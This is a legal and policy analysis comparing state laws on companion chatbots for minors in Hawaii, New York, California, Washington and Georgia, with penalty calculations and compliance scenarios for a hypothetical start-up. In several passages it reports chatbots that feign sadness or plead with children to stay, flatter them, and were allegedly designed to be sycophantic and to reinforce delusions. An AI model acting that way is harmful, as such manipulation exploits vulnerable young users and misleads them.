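Supporters of Article 48 argue that simulated friendship is itself the danger. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users abandon them, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them chatting. According to LaCasse, Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be "their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

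There is also good reason to cover general assistants, because a law limited to apps sold as companions would not protect a child who starts using a chatbot for homework and ends up confiding in it. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his parents' complaint. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that backed the bill, describes its subject broadly as "advanced chatbots used by children".

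On 13 October 2025, Newsom approved California's SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. He wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. His concern was reasonable, because developers cannot easily show that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply.

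The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* names three authors of Adam's Law, including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1064. Adam's Law meets Newsom's objection to AB 1064, which he vetoed, by requiring reasonable measures instead of proof that a product can't cause harm. New York's unqualified bans are closer to AB 1064.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, even though Adam Raine's parents are suing the company. Its support suggests that a large developer considers the duties workable, but it is weaker evidence that they suit everyone, because OpenAI had already introduced linked parent accounts and alerts about distress in September 2025. The American Innovators Network told legislators that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The Children's Advocacy Institute, by contrast, thought a twin bill, AB 2023, did too little for children, according to the California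 State Assembly.

### Vague terms and lost access to help

The Business Council (2026), a New York business group, objected that an earlier version of Article 48 would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar complaint about tutoring and coding assistants and raised free-speech concerns. The article doesn't require a complete ban, as the homework helper shows. But a company may decide that blocking teenagers is cheaper than rewriting its product. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025.

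The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the article leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can make rules to enforce the article, and rules with worked examples of flattery and personal matters would help a lot. Until those rules exist, operators will probably make their chatbots colder than the law requires.

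That could matter to children who have nobody else to ask. Yanes cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure doesn't measure whether the chatbots helped, but a California Legislature committee accepts in its analysis of Adam's Law that companion chatbots "can offer support and comfort".

Neither law prevents a chatbot from answering a child who asks for help. In New York, it can respond directly to "I feel awful" and suggest whom to call, but it can't claim to feel sorry, and it can't ask the next day whether things have improved. A school counsellor would do both, and losing the next-day question is probably more harmful than losing the expression of sympathy. California's law permits that question if it is necessary for the child's safety.

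### What both laws demand that Hawaii's does not

Act 248 doesn't require operators to check users' ages, and it lets them offer children a companion that remembers everything they confide and plays the role of a boyfriend. The table lists the requirements that are in both the New York and California laws but not in Act 248.

| Subject | Article 48 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Check before providing any banned feature | Determine every user's age, or give everyone the protections for children |
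| Memory | No use of older personal or health information | Off by default |
| Relationships | No stated or implied relationship | Reasonable measures against romance and claims of a special relationship |
| Emotions and humanity | No claims to either | Reasonable measures against both |
| Praise | No flattery or sycophancy | Reasonable measures against excessive praise |
| Seeking help | No encouragement to avoid professionals or appropriate adults | Reasonable measures against discouraging it |
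| Eating disorders, drugs and alcohol | No promotion or facilitation | Reasonable measures against encouragement |

Hawaii's law restricts chatbots' claims to be human only while a user is in a suicide or self-harm crisis. It has no counterpart to California's risk assessments, time limits, audits or advertising rules.

Hawaii's law is stricter on some techniques for keeping a child online. It covers rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which neither Article 48 nor Adam's Law mentions. A companion that gives a 13-year-old a surprise bonus to keep her chatting breaks Hawaii's rule, but it may comply with the other two laws as long as it doesn't flatter her or claim to care about her.

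## Enforcement, penalties and private lawsuits

Only the state can sue an operator for violating Act 248. Georgia's SB 540 and New York's two laws also name only the attorney general as enforcer, while California and Washington allow private lawsuits too. The laws count violations differently, which often affects the total penalty more than the amount set for each violation.

| Law | Public enforcer | Civil penalty | What counts as one violation | Private suits under the law |
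|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 248 | Attorney general or Office of Consumer Protection | $500 to $10,000 per violation | Each day; unsettled whether each user counts too | Barred |
| SB 243 | None named | None in the act | Not defined | Yes, for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law | Attorney general and local prosecutors | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Each violation, multiplied by the children affected | Yes, for children who suffer actual harm |
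| Article 47 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | Each day | None expressly |
| Article 48 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Not defined | None expressly |
| HB 2225 | Attorney general | Up to $7,500 per violation | Not defined | Yes, through the consumer protection act |
| SB 540 | Attorney general | Up to $10,000 per knowing violation | Each user on each day | None expressly |

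*New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary by Mitrani, gives the figures for Article 47 and says the penalties go into a new suicide prevention fund. SB 243 names no public enforcer, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices in general. Under Adam's Law, a local prosecutor's office keeps the penalties it wins, which gives it a reason to bring these cases.

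### How Hawaii counts violations

Act 248 makes every breach an unfair or deceptive act under section 480-2 of Hawaii's consumer protection law. Section 480-3.1, the Hawaii Legislature's *Civil penalty*, sets a minimum fine of $500 and a maximum of $10,000 for each violation, and counts each day as a separate violation. The state doesn't have to prove that the operator acted knowingly. A note to the section cites a Hawaii appeal decision that an owner who breaks section 480-2 while running a company must pay a separate fine from the company's, so the founder of a small companion app could owe one personally.

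The section doesn't specify whether a breach that affects ten children on one day is one violation or ten. The best guide is the Hawaii Supreme Court's decision in *State of Hawaiʻi ex rel. Shikada v. Bristol-Myers Squibb Company* (2023). Hawaii had sued the makers of Plavix, a blood thinner, for failing to warn patients that the drug worked less well in people with certain genes. The trial judge fined them $834 million, at $1,000 for each prescription.

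The Supreme Court set the fine aside because the judge had decided before the trial that the missing warning mattered to patients, so the companies could not contest the point. It also discussed how to count violations, using the trial judge's comparison between an unlawful billboard, which is counted by the days it hangs, and thousands of unlawful mailers, which are counted individually. Counting prescriptions made sense only if the missing information was important to patients, because only then was each prescription without it a new injury. The state's other claim, that the companies had suppressed research, was more like the billboard.

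A missing AI notice could fit either comparison. The state would argue that the operator failed each child separately, at the start of each session. The operator would answer that it made one design mistake, and that the notice would have changed nothing because the children knew they were talking to a machine. That answer wouldn't defeat the case, because a missing notice violates Act 248 whether or not anyone was misled. But it could persuade a judge to count violations by day instead of by child.

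Penalties limited to $10,000 per violation can still add up to hundreds of millions of dollars. After the Plavix case went back for a new trial, a court awarded the state $916 million, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *State Awarded More Than $900 Million Against Major Pharmaceutical Manufacturers of Plavix* (2024). The companies settled a year later for $700 million, according to the department's *Governor Green, Attorney General Lopez Announce $700 Million Settlement in Plavix Lawsuit* (2025).

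### Hawaii's bar on private suits

Act 248 does not create a private right of action, and nothing in it may "support a private right of action under any other law". Without this restriction, a user injured by a breach of Act 248 could have sued under Hawaii's consumer protection law, which normally lets a consumer injured by an unfair or deceptive act recover $1,000 or three times the damage, whichever is greater.

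None of the other six statutes bars private claims so broadly. Adam's Law rules them out only under the Unfair Competition Law, and Georgia's SB 540 expressly preserves other remedies. Wording like Hawaii's is more common in privacy law, including Virginia's and California's consumer privacy acts. Hawaii does allow private suits under another of its technology laws, the data-breach law. Under that law's *Penalties; civil action* section, a business that breaks the rules owes injured people their actual damages.

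Two subsections after the bar, Act 248 provides that its duties and remedies are "cumulative" to those under other law and don't relieve an operator of any of them. The two clauses can be reconciled. Private plaintiffs can't base a claim on Act 248, but the later clause preserves claims under other law.

Suppose a 15-year-old in Honolulu harms herself after a companion chatbot answered each of her goodbyes with a plea to stay. Her parents can't sue for a breach of the ban on discouraging users from disengaging, but they can still sue for negligence or a defective product, or argue that the chatbot's behaviour was unfair under the general consumer law.

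The bar would make that last argument harder. In the Plavix case, the Hawaii Supreme Court held that a practice is unfair if it meets any one of three criteria: it offends public policy, it is unethical or oppressive, or it substantially injures consumers. Act 248 is the most obvious statutory source of public policy here, but the parents probably can't rely on it because they would be using it to support a private claim. They would then have to meet one of the other two criteria.

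It is less clear whether a jury in the negligence case could hear about the act. Courts often accept a defendant's breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness. The operator would argue that this also uses the act to "support" a private claim. The parents would answer that their right to sue comes from negligence law, and that the act only helps to show what a careful company would have done. The parents' reading seems slightly better because the clause refers to a right of action, not to evidence, but a court could accept either one.

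### One breach under the seven laws

Suppose an operator knows that 200 of its users in each state are minors, and for ten days it shows them no notice that they are talking to AI. Each minor has one session of less than an hour a day, so the operator misses 2,000 notices in each of Hawaii, Washington and Georgia. The table treats all the laws as if they were in force and uses SB 243's rules for minors as they stand in December 2026.

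| Law | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act 248, counting days | 10 × $500 to $10,000 | $5,000 to $100,000 |
| Act 248, counting each child on each day | 200 × 10 × $500 to $10,000 | $1 million to $20 million |
| SB 243, private suits | 200 × $1,000, if every child proves an injury and has one violation | $200,000, or more if actual damages are higher |
| Adam's Law | 200 × $5,000 or $15,000, if the ten days are one violation | Up to $1 million if negligent, $3 million if intentional |
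| Article 47 | 10 × $15,000 | Up to $150,000 |
| Article 48 | No notice duty | Nothing |
| HB 2225, counting each child once | 200 × $7,500 | Up to $1.5 million |
| HB 2225, counting each child on each day | 200 × 10 × $7,500 | Up to $15 million |
| SB 540 | 200 × 10 × $10,000 | Up to $20 million |

Georgia's ceiling is about 133 times that of New York's Article 47 for the same conduct, and the gap grows with the number of users. With 20,000 children, Georgia's ceiling would be $2 billion and Article 47's would still be $150,000. With only one child, Article 47's ceiling would be higher, at $150,000 against Georgia's $100,000. Article 47's penalty is therefore a serious threat to a start-up but a minor cost to a large company, though the attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to comply.

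Hawaii's minimum fine could instead make penalties too large. Suppose a software fault hid the notice from 20,000 children for ten days. If a court counted each child on each day as a separate violation, it would have to impose at least $100 million, even for an honest mistake. A judge who thought that absurd could count only the days, which would put the fine between $5,000 and $100,000. Hawaii's legislature could fix this by specifying how to count violations, as Georgia's did.

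### Georgia's knowledge requirement and cure period

Georgia limits civil penalties to "knowing" violations, so the $20 million ceiling applies only if the operator knew that it wasn't showing the notice. Knowing that the users are minors isn't enough. If a fault hides the notice and the operator discovers it after seven days but takes three more to fix it, the ceiling is probably 200 × 3 × $10,000, or $6 million. For the first seven days, the attorney general could still seek compensatory damages, legal costs and a court order.

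The attorney general also has full discretion over whether to give a first-time offender 30 days to correct a violation. This cure period isn't available for knowing misconduct, sexual exploitation of a minor or misconduct related to self-harm. An operator that qualifies has not acted knowingly and so wouldn't owe a civil penalty anyway, but the cure period can help it avoid a lawsuit over damages and costs.

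Act 248, HB 2225, Article 48 and California's two laws have no cure period. A Hawaii operator that finds and fixes a fault within an hour has still broken the law that day, although a prosecutor may well decide not to sue.

### Destroying data and algorithms

Omitting a notice carries no penalty under Article 48 because the article doesn't require one. The article also defines deception in terms of what the chatbot outputs, and a missing notice isn't an output, so the definition doesn't support an argument the state might make that the omission deceives minors about whether the chatbot is a machine.

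If the same chatbot instead flattered each of the 200 children once, the state could count 200 violations, with a maximum penalty of $5 million, because the law bans providing an unsafe feature to a user. The operator would argue that one feature is one violation, with a maximum of $25,000. The text also doesn't rule out counting every flattering message, which would produce a far higher figure if the chatbot sent each child many of them.

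The New York State Senate also gave the attorney general an unusual remedy. A court can order an operator to give up what it gained from a violation, including by destroying "unlawfully obtained data" and any algorithm trained on it. This could cost a company that trains its models on users' conversations much more than the fine, because one set of conversations is hard to remove from a trained model and the company might have to retrain from an earlier version.

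The state would have most difficulty showing that the operator obtained the data unlawfully, because Article 48 mostly restricts what a chatbot outputs and how it uses old information, not what it collects. The strongest example is probably a child's answer to a banned question. If a chatbot asks a 12-year-old, unprompted, whether she feels lonely, and the operator trains its next model on her reply, the state can argue that the operator got the reply by breaking the law.

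The attorney general can also go to court when an operator is "about to" commit a violation. Article 48 voids contract terms that shift liability to users. It also makes affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would otherwise frustrate recovery.

### What a California plaintiff has to prove

Under California's SB 243, a plaintiff must prove that the operator broke the law and that she suffered "injury in fact" as a result, meaning a real harm to her personally and not just the violation itself. Unlike a private plaintiff under the state's Unfair Competition Law, she doesn't have to show that she lost money or property. Once she proves an injury, she can recover $1,000 per violation without proving the injury's dollar value, plus reasonable legal fees.

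In the example of the missing notice, a 14-year-old who always knew that the companion was software would struggle to show any injury. A boy who spent $60 on virtual gifts because he thought a real girl was receiving them would have a good case if he could also prove that the operator knew he was a minor. If he won, he would be entitled to $1,000.

Adam's Law will make such cases harder. It moves the duties towards children into a new chapter of the state's code, and SB 243's $1,000 minimum for damages applies only to the old one. From July 2027, the boy would have to show actual harm, so his claim under Adam's Law would fail. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". He might still sue under SB 243's general notice rule if a reasonable person would have mistaken the chatbot for a human.

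Private suits under Adam's Law cover breaches of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and barred outputs, including unlawful advertising during a chat. Only prosecutors can pursue failures to check ages, assess risks or arrange an audit, or breaches of the limits on selling and sharing children's data. A parent may sue on behalf of a harmed child. The law doesn't address cases where the child has died, though the child's estate could probably bring the claim.

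### What a Washington plaintiff has to prove

In Washington, a private plaintiff suing under the consumer protection act must prove five elements, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Hangman Ridge* (1986): an unfair or deceptive act, its occurrence in trade or commerce, an effect on the public interest, an injury to the plaintiff's business or property, and causation. Under HB 2225, any breach satisfies the first three. The plaintiff still has to prove the injury and that the breach caused it.

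The Washington State Legislature seems to have allowed private suits deliberately. HB 1170, another AI bill it passed in the same session, links violations to the consumer protection act only "for actions brought by the attorney general", while HB 2225 has no such limit. LexBlog traces HB 2225's approach to Washington's My Health My Data Act, a health privacy law.

The phrase "business or property" seriously limits claims because it excludes emotional distress and, in general, the medical costs of a personal injury. Suppose a Seattle mother pays $20 a month for her daughter's companion app, and the app makes the girl feel guilty whenever she tries to leave. If the mother can show that she would have cancelled had she known this, a year's fees count as a $240 loss. If the daughter has panic attacks as a result, that harm matters far more, but it doesn't count under this act. The family would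 have to sue over it for negligence or under product liability law.

Washington has no equivalent of California's $1,000 minimum. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), a successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and legal fees and obtain a court order. The judge may triple the damages, up to a limit of $25,000 according to Mondaq. The mother could therefore receive at most $720, plus her lawyer's fees. Few people would sue alone for that sum, although many subscribers might sue together.

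The state can sue without showing such losses. The Washington State Legislature's *Civil penalties* sets a penalty of up to $7,500 for each violation. A further $5,000 applies to practices that target people for characteristics including age, according to a Washington State Legislature report on the bill that raised the penalties. The extra $5,000 might apply to a companion marketed to children, but probably not to a general app that failed to show them a notice. If it applied to all 2,000 missed notices in the example, the maximum penalty would rise from $15 million to $25 million.

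### State lawsuits so far

The main state lawsuits against chatbot companies rest on older, general laws. Kentucky isn't one of the twelve states with a companion chatbot statute, but it has sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, alleging that a human-like design and weak safeguards exposed minors to harm. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes claims under consumer protection, privacy and related laws.

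Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to EPIC, the state relies on its law against unfair and deceptive practices and argues that the sale of ChatGPT is a public nuisance and breaches a duty of care. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also accuse the company of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and misleading consumers about safety. They are seeking civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI replied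 that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

None of the eight is among the five states compared here. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed companion chatbot laws, but they don't take effect until 2027, so those states had to use general consumer law for past conduct. Under general consumer law, a state can also challenge misleading advertising about safety, which Act 248 doesn't mention, and doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. Hawaii's attorney general could bring a similar case under section 480-2 without relying on Act 248.

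Act 248 makes it an unfair or deceptive practice for a covered companion to plead with a known minor to stay. Once the state proves that this happened, it does not have to prove separately that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

New York and California, whose first companion laws were already in force, are leading a wider investigation of OpenAI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported the investigation in June. It could lead to claims under Article 47 if the attorney general concludes that ChatGPT meets the three-part relationship test. Prosecutors have had less time to use Hawaii's law, which is less than five months old.

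The states' campaign against social media suggests how such cases may end. The October suits against OpenAI came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, while only eight are suing OpenAI, seven of them Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). This smaller, more partisan group may have less bargaining power.

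### Whether individuals should be able to sue

The best argument for private suits is that families have often acted before the states. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI more than a year before Kentucky did, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. An attorney general's office has limited staff and many other industries to watch, and its priorities can change after an election. Private suits also compensate the person harmed, while Hawaii's fine goes to the state.

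The case against private lawsuits is strongest where the breach is technical or the rules are vague, as the Reason Foundation said of Washington's bill. A prosecutor can decide that a single excessive compliment isn't worth a lawsuit, but a private lawyer hoping for fees may sue over it. Minimum damages increase the risk. If a California app with 100,000 users omitted the warning that companions may not suit some minors, damages of $1,000 each would total $100 million. The injury requirement should defeat most of those claims, though a small company might settle before a court ruled on that.

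These objections don't justify barring a child who has suffered serious harm from suing. She would have to prove what happened to her, so there is little danger of a windfall. Hawaii's bar treats her the same as a user who missed a label and suffered no harm. She can still sue for negligence, but she may have to argue that a companion shouldn't beg a child to stay, even though the legislature has already decided that.

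Adam's Law is a better compromise because it reserves private suits for actual harm and leaves other violations to prosecutors. Its weakness is the threshold of serious emotional distress, which could exclude a child who was miserable for months but never saw a doctor. Hawaii could adopt a similar rule with a lower threshold and still protect operators from mass claims over a missing label.

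## Running one product under five states' laws

A company that offers the same companion chatbot in all five states can apply the strictest rule to every user, run a different version in each state, or stop offering it to minors or in a particular state. Each option has drawbacks, and most companies will probably combine them.

### A start-up with 50,000 users

Suppose a start-up called Fern sells a companion chatbot as a phone app built on another company's language model. The chatbot remembers users, asks about their feelings and can play a romantic partner, but it doesn't produce sexually explicit content. Fern has 50,000 users in the five states, spread roughly in proportion to population, and a tenth of the users are minors. One adult in ten pays $10 a month, while minors use the app free. The figures are invented.

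| State | Minors | Adults | Paying adults | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2,450 | 22,050 | 2,205 | $264,600 |
| New York | 1,250 | 11,250 | 1,125 | $135,000 |
| Georgia | 700 | 6,300 | 630 | $75,600 |
| Washington | 500 | 4,500 | 450 | $54,000 |
| Hawaii | 100 | 900 | 90 | $10,800 |
| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 4,500 | $540,000 |

Fern's hardest decision is how to handle New York's rule, which requires it to check an adult's age before the companion may use personal information from an earlier session. Suppose each check costs $1, one adult in ten refuses or fails it, and paying adults cancel if they lose the companion's memory. The next table compares four options.

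| Choice | Cost of checks | Adults without memory | Revenue lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's check in all five states | $45,000 | 4,500 | $54,000 |
| New York's check only in New York | $11,250 | 1,125 | $13,500 |
| No checks, and New York's version for minors given to everyone | None | 45,000 | Up to $540,000 |
| Withdrawal from New York | None | None outside New York | $135,000 |

The results depend heavily on how many adults refuse to be checked. If three in ten did, Fern would lose $162,000 a year in revenue by checking everyone, more than it would lose by leaving New York.

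### What one design can cover

Fern can meet most of its duties with one design for all five states. The table shows that design and what is left over.

| Subject | One design for all five states | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | At the start of each session and every hour, with a suggestion to take a break | Nothing, if everyone also sees California's suitability warning |
| Claims to be human | None to any user, and no claims to be conscious | New York's ban on suggesting human emotions to minors |
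| Crisis protocol | Georgia's steps, including escalation, with evidence-based detection | California's parent alerts or direct connection to 988 for children |
| Conversations with minors | No sexual content, romance, pleas to stay or surprise rewards | New York's bans on opinions, flattery and older personal information |
| Parental tools | A linked parent account with time limits and a switch for relationship features | California's default settings, which only a parent can change |
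| Crisis referrals | One log | Separate reports or public notices in four states |

If Fern shows everyone hourly notices, it doesn't need to know a user's age to time them. But an adult who talks for four hours and ten minutes will see five notices, while the strictest rule for adults requires only two. The research on reminders gives little reason to think the extra three help. Fern could switch to notices every three hours for adults whose age it has checked.

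Georgia's protocol is the best starting point because of its escalation rule. Hawaii and California also require Fern to use evidence-based methods, and Washington and California require it to publish the details.

The reports differ mainly in where Fern sends them, so it can describe its protocol once and reuse most of the text. Since the states don't specify whether to count messages, conversations or people, Fern should record all three for each referral, along with the user's state. It can then produce whichever count a regulator asks for.

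California's law adds the most work. Fern needs no independent audit before 2032 because its revenue is far below $500 million, but it must assess the risks to children before each material update. According to GovBuddy's copy of Adam's Law, operators that admit children must also give outsiders a way to report incidents, promote their parental controls and test the app's safety features on samples of children and parents. The first test is due by 1 January 2028, and testing must be repeated every two years. Small companies are not exempt from these tests. One risk assessment may cover several comparable chatbots, and an assessment made under another law counts if it is similar enough in scope and effect.

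### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

No state is strictest on every subject. Hawaii has the strictest rule on chatbots pleading with users to stay, Washington on claims to adults that the chatbot is human, Georgia on escalation, and New York on what a chatbot may say to a child. A product that follows the strictest rule on every subject therefore meets a combination of requirements that no single state imposes.

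The attraction is that Fern would have only one version to build and test, and it wouldn't need to know where its users were. Many new state laws would also require no changes, because Fern would already comply with them.

Giving everyone New York's version for minors would be simpler, but all 45,000 adults would lose the memory and the romance. The product would also stop asking unprompted questions about feelings, so it would probably no longer meet the three-part relationship test in Hawaii, Georgia and New York's Article 47. Those three of the seven laws would then no longer apply, because Fern would no longer be selling a companion.

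Checking every adult's age is less drastic, but 3,375 of the 4,500 adults who lose the chatbot's memory live outside New York, in states that don't require this check. California, for instance, accepts the age signal from the user's phone. A widower in Spokane who has talked to the chatbot about his wife every evening for a year would have to start over in each conversation because he didn't want to send a picture of his face to a start-up.

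Extending the checks also puts more people's data at risk of theft. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540 partly because identity documents and biometric data attract thieves. That objection is overstated for Georgia's law, which requires a check only before sexually explicit features. It is a better argument against running New York's checks in every state, which would raise the number of adults Fern checks from 11,250 to 45,000. Deleting the data immediately, as New York requires, would reduce the risk but not remove it.

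Strict rules can also conflict with each other. Georgia requires escalation when signs of a crisis recur, and Fern can recognise a recurrence across days only by using the user's earlier messages. New York bars the use of a minor's older health information. If Fern applied New York's rule to its crisis detector in Georgia, it might break Georgia's law. Fern should keep the detector separate from the companion's memory and give only the detector access to old messages, although Article 48 doesn't clearly permit that for minors in New York.

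If Fern advertises New York's protections in every state but doesn't deliver them in Hawaii, that state could call the advertisement deceptive under its general consumer law, even where Act 248 doesn't require the protection.

### A different version for each state

If Fern runs New York's check only in New York, it saves $33,750 on checks and keeps $40,500 a year in subscriptions that it would lose by checking everyone. But it has to keep track of where each user is.

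Article 48 applies based on where the user is, not where she lives. Suppose a 16-year-old from Atlanta opens the app on a school trip to Albany. If Fern relies on her home address, it gives her Georgia's version, and the companion's first question about something she said last week breaks New York's law. Article 48 requires actual knowledge of a minor's age but not of her location, so the text gives Fern no defence for not knowing about the trip. Fern must also turn off the memory for an adult tourist from Honolulu while he is in Manhattan if it has never checked his age.

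Fern should therefore look up each user's location at the start of every session. It can estimate this from the internet address, but many people use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. If Fern gets the location wrong for 2% of its New York users, 250 people receive another state's version, including about 25 minors. An attorney general would probably have better cases to bring than one over a location error caused by a VPN, but the article doesn't excuse the mistake. The phone's location service is harder to deceive, but using it requires the user's permission and gives Fern, which already holds users' intimate conversations, a record of where they are.

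Separate versions also create more chances to miss a change in the law. Fern has four dates to watch in a little over a year:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | HB 2225 and Article 48 begin, as does California's duty to determine age |
| 25 January 2027 | New York's detailed rules on age checks replace its interim test |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 540, most of Adam's Law and California's reports begin |
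| 1 January 2028 | Hawaii's reports begin, and California's first test with children and parents is due |

The 25 January date is the easiest to overlook. A face-scanning service that counts as a reasonable method on 24 January may not qualify the next day if no accredited body has certified it. New York's attorney general can also add to the list of banned features by regulation, so a company that reads only new statutes could miss a newly banned feature.

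As a compromise, Fern could avoid many of these problems by giving known minors in every state the same version and varying only the age check for adults. The minors' version would follow New York's rules and add California's time limits and Hawaii's ban on pleas to stay. The girl from Atlanta would get the same companion in Albany as at home. Mistakes about location would matter mainly for adults whose age Fern hadn't checked.

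The compromise denies the 3,750 minors outside New York at least some memory features that their own states allow. Hawaii, Washington and Georgia let a companion remember what a minor tells it. California allows this for safety and some settings, or more widely if a parent agrees. A 17-year-old in Savannah who practises Spanish with the companion might have to explain every evening which verbs she finds hard. More seriously, the companion could not ask a boy in Sacramento about a bad night the next day, which California allows for his safety. The compromise is probably still the best choice for a small company, because errors about a user's location would do the least harm. A larger company could afford to give California's minors their own version.

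### Withdrawing from minors or from a state

Fern has a financial reason to exclude minors, because they bring in no revenue and most of the duties described above exist to protect them. If Fern bans them, it no longer needs California's risk assessments, parental controls or tests with families, and New York's feature list applies only to adults whose age Fern hasn't checked.

Even with a ban, Fern would still have to provide adults with the AI notices and the crisis protocol, and file reports. It would also have to determine users' ages in California and check adults' ages in New York, because an "18 and over" line in the terms of service satisfies neither state.

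If Fern scanned the faces of all 5,000 minors with the best system in NIST's tests, about 85 would pass as adults and get the romance and memory features that the minors' version leaves out. Fern would probably miss many more in Hawaii and Washington if it only asked people to type a birth date, as those states allow.

When Fern discovers that a user is 15, it has to follow the rules for minors until it closes the account. It shouldn't always close the account immediately. If a boy mentions his age while writing about suicide, locking him out mid-conversation could be the worst response, so the crisis protocol should run first. Some of the children Fern turns away will move to companions with weaker safeguards, though nobody can say how many.

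Leaving New York altogether makes less sense on these figures. After the cost of the checks and the lost subscriptions, Fern still makes $110,250 there in the first year. It should leave only if the extra engineering, legal advice and legal risk would cost more than that.

Hawaii, by contrast, brings in only $10,800 a year, which would pay for less than three days of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour. If Hawaii were the only state with a chatbot law, Fern might well leave the state. But a product that already complies in the other four states needs little more for Hawaii than the annual report and a stricter filter on the chatbot's pleas for users to stay. The main reason to leave would be fear of breaking the rule on those pleas, since Hawaii allows no defence of reasonable measures under that rule and sets a minimum fine.

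Withdrawing from a state doesn't end the problem of location either, because a New Yorker with a VPN can still open an app that Fern has blocked in New York. Fern could argue that it wasn't providing the app to her at all, and that argument would be stronger than if it had sent her the wrong version.

### More states and more bills

Fern's plan has to allow for more than the five states, since seven others had also passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during 2026. That figure includes bills no longer pending, and some of the bills would amend or duplicate others. Justine Gluck, one of the tracker's compilers, told Levy that other states could model their laws on California's or New York's approach when their legislatures reconvene in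 2027.

Fern's single design would face different requirements in the seven other states. According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, so Fern couldn't escape them by removing the unprompted questions. Colorado also requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Connecticut forbids offering a companion to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions, and a record of careful filtering may not meet that standard. A company that serves minors under one design in the five states compared here might therefore have to exclude them in Connecticut.

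### What is known about the cost

Legislators' own estimates cover the cost to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of the twin of Adam's Law, estimated a one-time cost of at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to write audit regulations. Enforcement would cost at least as much each year if the state's Department of Justice hired staff for it. Adam's Law as enacted no longer requires the attorney general to write those regulations, so much of the one-time cost should disappear.

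The estimate for California's first law was lower. In the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the health department said its existing staff could collect and publish the crisis reports. Both analyses also included court costs of about $1,000 for each hour a courtroom is open, with the total unknown.

None of these figures shows what an operator pays. California doesn't know how many operators there are, and its Senate Committee on Appropriations could cite only an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide. Companies have also had little time to measure their costs, since only three of the seven statutes apply to them so far.

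Trade groups say the costs are heavy, but they have mostly described them without giving numbers. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that audits under European law cause "significant expense" and a continuous loop of auditing, and that yearly risk assessments for a single product are impracticable. The committee's summary of these objections contains no dollar figure.

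### Whether small companies bear most of the cost

The American Innovators Network has a sound basis for its complaint that assessments and audits would cost start-ups disproportionately. A risk assessment takes about the same work for a product with 50,000 users as for one with 10 million. If the fixed work of compliance cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), Fern would pay $2 per user, or about 19% of its revenue. A company with 10 million users would pay one cent per user.

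That objection, however, was to a draft that required risk assessments and audits every year. The final version of Adam's Law costs companies less to follow. It requires an assessment only before a company releases a new or materially changed product. It requires audits every two years and exempts smaller companies from them until 2032. Big companies asked for the longer interval, and so did Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill to protect adults as well.

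Start-ups can also reuse work from one state to the next because the states have copied so much from one another. Three of the seven statutes share a definition almost word for word, and Hawaii requires nearly the same information in its annual report as California does. CalChamber told legislators that other states were replicating SB 243, though it meant this as a reason to wait and learn from that law before passing another.

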